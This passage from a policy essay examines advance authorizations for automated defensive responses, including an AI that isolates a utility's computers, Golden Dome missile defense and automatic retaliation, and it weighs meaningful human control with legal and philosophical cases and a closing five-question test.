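Suppose the rule triggers 40 times a week, 5% of the triggers are false, and each false one isolates 20 computers for the full 30 minutes. The organization would then lose 40 × 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 20 machine-hours a week. If isolation lasted 24 hours, the weekly loss would be 960 machine-hours. The 5% is an assumption, and an intruder could raise the false-trigger rate with decoys, so the board should also consider what happens if every trigger is false.

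| Triggers in a week | Lost machine-hours, 30-minute limit | Lost machine-hours, 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40, of which 5% are false | 20 | 960 |
| 40, all false | 400 | 19,200 |
| 70 (the daily maximum), all false | 700 | 33,600 |

The last row does not depend on how good the AI is. In that case, the utility would lose the equivalent of about 18 people's 40-hour weeks under the shorter limit, which is unpleasant but bearable. Under the longer limit, 200 of its 2,000 computers would be out of use at any time.

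These figures leave out the healthy neighbors that the AI isolates during real attacks. If only one of the 20 computers is infected each time, the 38 real triggers take healthy computers offline for up to 361 more machine-hours a week. An AI that can tell which neighbors are at risk could greatly reduce this loss, which is the best reason to give it a choice. A trial in which the AI recommends but does not act would show whether it chooses better than a fixed rule.

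### The same rule on someone else's system

Now suppose the malware gets its commands from a server owned by a hosting company in another country. The AI has found the server and could log in and delete the program that sends the commands. Adding that action to the list of permitted responses would take one line, but most of the authorization would no longer be valid.

| Part | Does it still hold? |
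|---|---|
| Grantor | No. The board cannot give permission to enter a computer that the utility does not own, and doing so without the owner's consent is generally a crime. |
| Holder | Only technically. The same software could carry out the act, but it has no legal authority to do so. |
| Trigger | No. The sensors show that an office computer is infected, but not who controls the server or whether its owner is another victim. |
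| Permitted response | No. The utility can reconnect an isolated computer, but it may be unable to restore what it deletes on the server. |
| Limits | Mostly not. The utility can cap the number of servers but does not know who depends on them, and ending the action after 30 minutes does not restore a deleted file. |
| Expiry and review | The date holds. The review does not, because the utility can't see the damage and the people who suffered it have no seat on its board. |

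The estimate of losses doesn't hold either. The board could accept 20 lost machine-hours because the utility itself would bear the loss. If the server also handles a clinic's appointments, the clinic bears a loss it never agreed to.

Japan's law fills some of these gaps. Parliament grants the power, public officials hold it, and a commission outside the police and the military gives permission. The law can't fill all of them, because Japan's parliament has no more authority over a server in another country than the utility's board does. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada therefore expects disputes over sovereignty. An exception for urgent cases would make these disputes worse, since officials who have no time to ask their own commission probably have no time to ask a foreign government.

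The utility can instead block all traffic between its own network and the server, and send the evidence to the hosting company and the police. This is a better choice, and it needs no new authority. The server can still attack other people, which is a real drawback, but a government should decide whether to stop that.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will also have to leave some choices to machines. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said on September 14, 2026, that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. The authorization for such a system has to cover the shift to more automation as well as each shot.

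The program's case for automation begins with interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant explain that an interceptor can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and only if its orbit has brought it close enough. If the engine burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 30 seconds to confirm the launch, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive, 30 seconds remain for the decision to fire. An officer could approve one shot in that time, but could not match hundreds of interceptors with hundreds of missiles while sorting out decoys and debris. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, argues for a network that can respond in milliseconds and no longer depends on decisions at human speed, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

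The arithmetic supports letting software match interceptors to missiles, but an officer can still approve the engagement as a whole with a single decision in 30 seconds. Later layers of the shield leave more time, since a warhead from North Korea takes roughly half an hour to reach the American mainland. Golden Dome therefore needs a separate setting for each layer, because a single switch for the whole system would automate decisions that people still have time to make.

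The first stage of the Golden Dome missile shield, due by 2028, gives the least reason to automate, because people can handle a few missiles much more easily than hundreds. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, this stage will use much of what the Pentagon already owns to deter a limited attack by a rogue nation or a decapitation strike.

A decapitation strike, however, makes it difficult to decide who may change the state. If only the president can change it, the attack may kill the president first, since a missile from a submarine off the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. If the software can raise its own level of automation, a false alarm could raise it too, or an enemy could stage a few launches to see how the system reacts.

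A reasonable compromise would let the software reduce its own freedom to act but never increase it. The commander of US Northern Command, which defends the homeland, could hold written authority to increase it if the president could not be reached in time. That authority should cover one layer at a time, lapse after six hours, and require evidence from a source other than the sensor that raised the alarm. The commander would have to report each use immediately, and the law should name a successor in case the commander dies.

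Nobody has announced such a rule, and in October 2026 officials were still working out much simpler matters. A planning session late that month was to define the roles of Golden Dome's three main operations centers, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. The deputy commander of the military task force preparing to run the shield said "there's a lot we still have to figure out," according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). Pentagon officials hoped to field an early version of the shield by the end of 2027.

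Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they complain that the government has ordered sensors and interceptors without ordering the rule that connects them. They found no contract for writing, rehearsing or testing that rule. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Those tests can show that a radar's data reaches the right launcher, but they would not settle who may let the launcher fire. The program plans larger tests over the next year if Congress provides the money, and these would be a good opportunity for the actual commanders to practice changing the level of automation.

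Other critics object to the cost or the effect on rivals. Guetlein estimates $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office put a system that fully meets President Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. El Cronista reports that the Congressional Research Service asked in a November 4 report how Russia and China might respond. Opponents of missile defense have long argued that a country with a good shield might strike first because it would fear retaliation less. A sudden move to automatic fire during a crisis could look like preparation for a first strike, even if an American commander meant it as a precaution.

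Shooting down a Russian rocket by mistake could also start the war that the shield is supposed to prevent. Rockets reach orbit more than 200 times a year, so nearly every launch that a satellite detects in peacetime is harmless, and a satellite launch can look much like an attack in its first minute. Even in its most automated state, the orbiting layer should therefore fire only at launches from places and in directions that its commander has listed for that crisis. The list should leave out known spaceports unless a person adds them.

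## Judging whether the decision is still a human one

Suppose that at noon a Golden Dome commander lists the launch sites whose rockets may be destroyed, and at four o'clock an interceptor destroys a rocket from one of them. The commander made a decision, but not about that particular rocket. Supporters of advance approval think the noon decision can be enough, and may even be better than one made at four, while critics think nobody decided to destroy that rocket.

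### For and against deciding early

A body with legal authority can take time to consider a rule before adopting it. The SEC heard objections to the trading-halt rule before making it permanent. An official who had to decide during a crash would have only minutes, and would be getting phone calls from banks that stood to gain or lose. The rule also halts trading for everyone, no matter who owns the shares. Traders can read it beforehand, and if it works badly, the public knows which commissioners approved it.

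An authorization has these advantages only if the grantor decided calmly and publicly. Congress passed the 2001 authorization three days after the September 11 attacks, and Eisenhower's nuclear instructions stayed secret for about four decades.

Critics' first objection is that drafters cannot foresee every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its drafters may not have thought about roller skates. A guard at the gate can work out what the rule is for and let a child on skates through, but an automatic barrier can only apply the definition its designers chose.

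Even if the drafters had foreseen everything, a person whom the response harms can complain that nobody considered their case. That person may also have had no say in the rule, just as the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 had no part in writing the American rules of engagement. Writers on precommitment, the practice of limiting one's own later choices, often cite Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. But Odysseus bound only himself. The political theorist Jon Elster, who had used the story to explain constitutions, later pointed out that constitution-makers often bind other people instead.

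People can also pass the blame to one another. If the utility's software wrongly cuts off a department, the board can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the engineer who set the threshold, and the engineer can blame the board. Or the blame can fall on whoever was closest, as in a case that DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, describes in *The End of the Loop*. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or deployed it is known to have faced any consequences.

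These objections matter little for a 15-minute trading halt, because it mostly delays investors who could have read the rule, but they matter much more for an automatic response that could kill a stranger by mistake.

### Two conditions for control

What critics want to preserve is usually called "meaningful human control." In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it using a theory of free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under a powerful drug may fail the first condition by continuing to do what they know is wrong, while a victim of brainwashing fails the second because the reasons they respond to are someone else's.

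Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to machines by treating a weapon and the people behind it as a single decision-making process. They set two conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, in cases that could have happened as well as in those that did. In one example, a program learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies, and it gave the right answers. But it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

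The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver cannot control the car properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and then drive. Tracing is the best philosophical support for standing authorizations because it allows an early decision to count.

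The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody is properly in control, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The Patriot missile system came close to this in 2003, when testers knew that it misclassified targets but the crews who answered for each launch did not know this.

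Control in this sense does not make an act right. A commander who deliberately uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is guilty of the attack. The theory also leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether Phalanx is under human control.

### A trading halt, a ship's gun and an AI defender

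| System | Does it respond to the reasons and facts that matter? | Does someone understand it and answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halt | Partly: it responds to the size of a fall, not the cause | Yes: the exchanges write the rule and the SEC approves it in public |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes on an empty sea, no when friendly jets are near | Yes, if the captain knows that the gun does not check identification codes |
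| AI that chooses which computers to isolate | Unknown until engineers test it | Only if the utility names someone who understands the test results |

A 7% fall halts trading whatever caused it, which is tolerable because regulators want to give people time to think in every case. The 1988 rule is a clearer failure of tracking, because its fixed 250-point threshold gradually stopped serving the purpose regulators had approved it for.

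The Phalanx gun on its own fails the tracking condition, because it would treat a friendly jet that flew like a missile as a missile. But the condition applies to the whole system, including its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists their own lanes. A captain can do something similar by keeping friendly jets away from the ship or by keeping the gun in standby, so human control over Phalanx depends on the day's flight plan as well as on the gun.

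The utility can test its AI by replaying an old alarm with one fact changed. Suppose the AI isolated a neighboring computer that had exchanged files with the infected one. Engineers remove only the file exchange from the record. If the AI still isolates the neighbor, it may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as how busy that computer is at night. If it responds correctly to all 300 such changes in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3/n rule used for false alarms.

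DiNapoli argues that thorough testing can be enough to understand a large model, even though nobody can read its reasons from its code, and points out that Johannes Kepler described the motion of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained it. But a defensive AI, unlike a planet, receives software updates and faces adversaries who try to deceive it, so what engineers learn from tests holds only for the version and conditions they tested.

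### Spring guns, warrants and delegated power

In 1967, after years of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in their empty Iowa farmhouse. Marvin Katko came in to take old bottles and jars, opened the door, and lost part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971) because owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a petty thief who threatened nobody.

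Under the same principle, the utility's software may disconnect the utility's own computers but may not break into someone else's server. A better test is what the grantor could lawfully do in person while knowing only what the trigger detects. Had the Brineys been in the room, they would have seen a man looking for jars, but the shotgun was set to fire whenever the door opened, even if a child or a firefighter opened it.

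The comparison is weaker in war because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who threaten nobody at that moment, so the in-person rule would permit a great deal. The Brineys also had time for other measures, such as an alarm or a better lock, whereas a ship's crew facing a missile has seconds.

Warrants are a closer match in form. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld a search warrant that a judge had approved in advance but police could use only after a package of illegal material had reached the suspect's house. Federal search warrants also name the place to be searched and the items to be seized, and officers normally must carry out the search within 14 days.

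But the judge had evidence about one suspect, the officers could still decide not to enter, and a court could later exclude whatever they found. A rule against any future attacker names nobody, like the general warrants that let British officials search colonial homes for smuggled goods, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution was meant to prevent. The comparison supports authorizations that specify the equipment, the danger and a short period.

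Limits on delegating legislative power are relevant to how much the grantor may leave open. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that set duties in advance and told the president to apply them once he found that another country was treating American goods unfairly. The court reasoned that Congress had already made the law and the president only determined whether the event had happened. That arrangement closely resembles a trigger with a fixed response. An AI that chooses among responses has more freedom, as does a president who decides which groups the 2001 authorization covers.

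The limit is weak in practice, because the court has struck down federal laws on this ground only in the mid-1930s. The limit also assumes that power goes to officials whom Congress can summon. Congress can't usefully summon software, so a named person has to be available to answer for it.

### Automatic retaliation

An automatic defense prevents harm by acting, whereas automatic retaliation can prevent harm only by deterring the attack. If deterrence fails, the machine kills people without undoing the deaths the attack caused.

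The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why someone might still want such a machine. An enemy has little reason to believe a threat that would be pointless to carry out, but may believe it if the person making it can't back down. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the moral difficulty in 1978. If only a threat of retaliation can prevent a terrible attack, it may be right to intend to retaliate and still wrong to do it. Kavka added that a fully rational and good person couldn't form the intention, knowing there would be no reason to act on it later. The philosopher David Gauthier replied in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt the intention, it is also rational to carry it out.

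A machine avoids this puzzle, since nobody has to intend to do anything later. But switching it on is an act, and under the tracing condition whoever does so is responsible for the deaths that follow, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. A leader who switched it on could not claim to have only made a threat, and would have to justify accepting the risk that the machine would fire.

Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people, retaliation would kill another 10 million, and retaliation by mistake would provoke a reply that also killed 10 million. These figures and those below are invented, and deaths on both sides count equally.

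| Who retaliates | Yearly chance of attack | Retaliation after a real attack | Yearly chance of retaliation by mistake | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | Never | 0 | 200,000 |
| A person | 0.6% | Half the time | 0.01% | 92,000 |
| A machine | 0.5% | Always | 0.1% | 120,000 |

The machine is better than having no retaliation at all but worse than leaving the decision to a person. Even a machine that never misfired would lead to 100,000 expected deaths, because it always retaliates. This comparison depends on how much the certainty of retaliation adds to deterrence. If an enemy's doubt that a person would retaliate raised the chance of attack above about 0.8%, the machine would be better. Nobody can measure these chances well, but a government that wants the machine should have to argue that human retaliation deters much less than automatic retaliation.

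Averages also don't show who dies. In 1985 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined devices that automatically punish crimes and can't be called off. He argued that if people may protect themselves with such a threat, they do no wrong to an offender who knew of it and committed the crime anyway. His argument doesn't justify nuclear retaliation against cities, because most of the people retaliation would kill had no part in the decision to attack.

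Automatic retaliation fails the tracking condition as well. If a single missile had been launched by accident, a surviving leader would have good reason to hold back, but a machine that reacted only to the explosion would fire anyway. The Soviet Perimeter system at least left the last step to a crew who could refuse to launch.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that faster missile detection by AI will give leaders more time to decide, as some governments hope. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and people would have to check the AI's output because even a very accurate system can produce a rare false detection. If AI detected a launch five minutes sooner but its conclusion took eight minutes to verify, leaders would lose three minutes. Automatic retaliation would avoid this delay by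 removing the check. A state could then launch nuclear weapons in the honest but mistaken belief that it was under attack. According to Amoroso and colleagues, lawyers have barely examined this possibility.

### The whole process or each attack

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop, because which word applies depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance.

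DiNapoli proposes that people have meaningful control if they can understand and shape what a system does. They can exercise this control when designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. His main example is C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx. He argues that even when it fires without human involvement, its firing depends on the judgment of the engineers who decided what counts as an incoming shell. The US government rejects "human control" as an international standard, but DiNapoli thinks US testing and supervision already come close to meeting his version of it.

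Others insist on a human decision for each attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained, informed person has time to deliberate and is accountable for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has questioned whether human control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects its target.

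A person can also approve each attack while exercising little judgment. Amoroso and colleagues cite press investigations of Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. Unnamed sources said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, and that about 10% of the markings were mistaken. At that pace, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour, including about 18 marked in error, and checking their sex would catch few of those errors.

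Even so, DiNapoli's trade-off between stages goes too far, because it sets no minimum for any of them. It would allow a weapon that had been tested enough to attack people with no one able to stop it. In one of his own examples, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a city and fires in a street with a few civilians, which the law may allow. A human might have waited one more block, where there were no civilians. The programmers had built in the legal limit, but they couldn't foresee that street.

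A reasonable minimum is for a trained person to be able to refuse or stop any response that could kill, except against incoming munitions that leave no time for a decision. Officers at the Patriot battery near Karbala reportedly made such a refusal when they held fire the day after the battery had shot down a friendly jet.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Limits on target, place and time, like those on Phalanx, reduce that uncertainty.

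Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that on September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on a final report containing elements for a future agreement, but did not settle that agreement's legal form. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign then asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

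They got less than that at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on November 21. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement," although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The convention works by consensus, and Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding agreement, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

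The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. These rules would probably still allow Phalanx to be used against missiles. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, so supporters could write a treaty outside the convention. Governments took this route for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would bind few of the states most likely to build them.

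None of these talks covers trading halts or software that isolates a company's own computers, so the people who authorize such systems have to judge for themselves whether the decision is still a human one.

### A test for any authorization

| Question | How to check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the grantor lawfully do this in person, knowing only what the trigger shows? | Ask a lawyer who does not work on the project | Do not authorize it |
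| 2. Would the response change if an important fact changed? | Replay past cases with one fact altered | Narrow the trigger, or have a person check that fact |
| 3. Does one named person understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its mistakes? | Have that person describe, in writing, a case the system would get wrong | Leave the system off until someone can |
| 4. Have the people a mistake could harm had a say, directly or through a representative? | List each group and the vote or contract that gave it a say | Keep the response within the grantor's own property, or get their consent |
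| 5. Can someone stop or undo the response before the harm is permanent? | Time a drill on the real system | Allow it only against incoming munitions that leave no time to decide |

The Brineys' shotgun fails four of these questions. It may pass the third, because the couple knew exactly what the gun would do and the jury knew whom to hold responsible.
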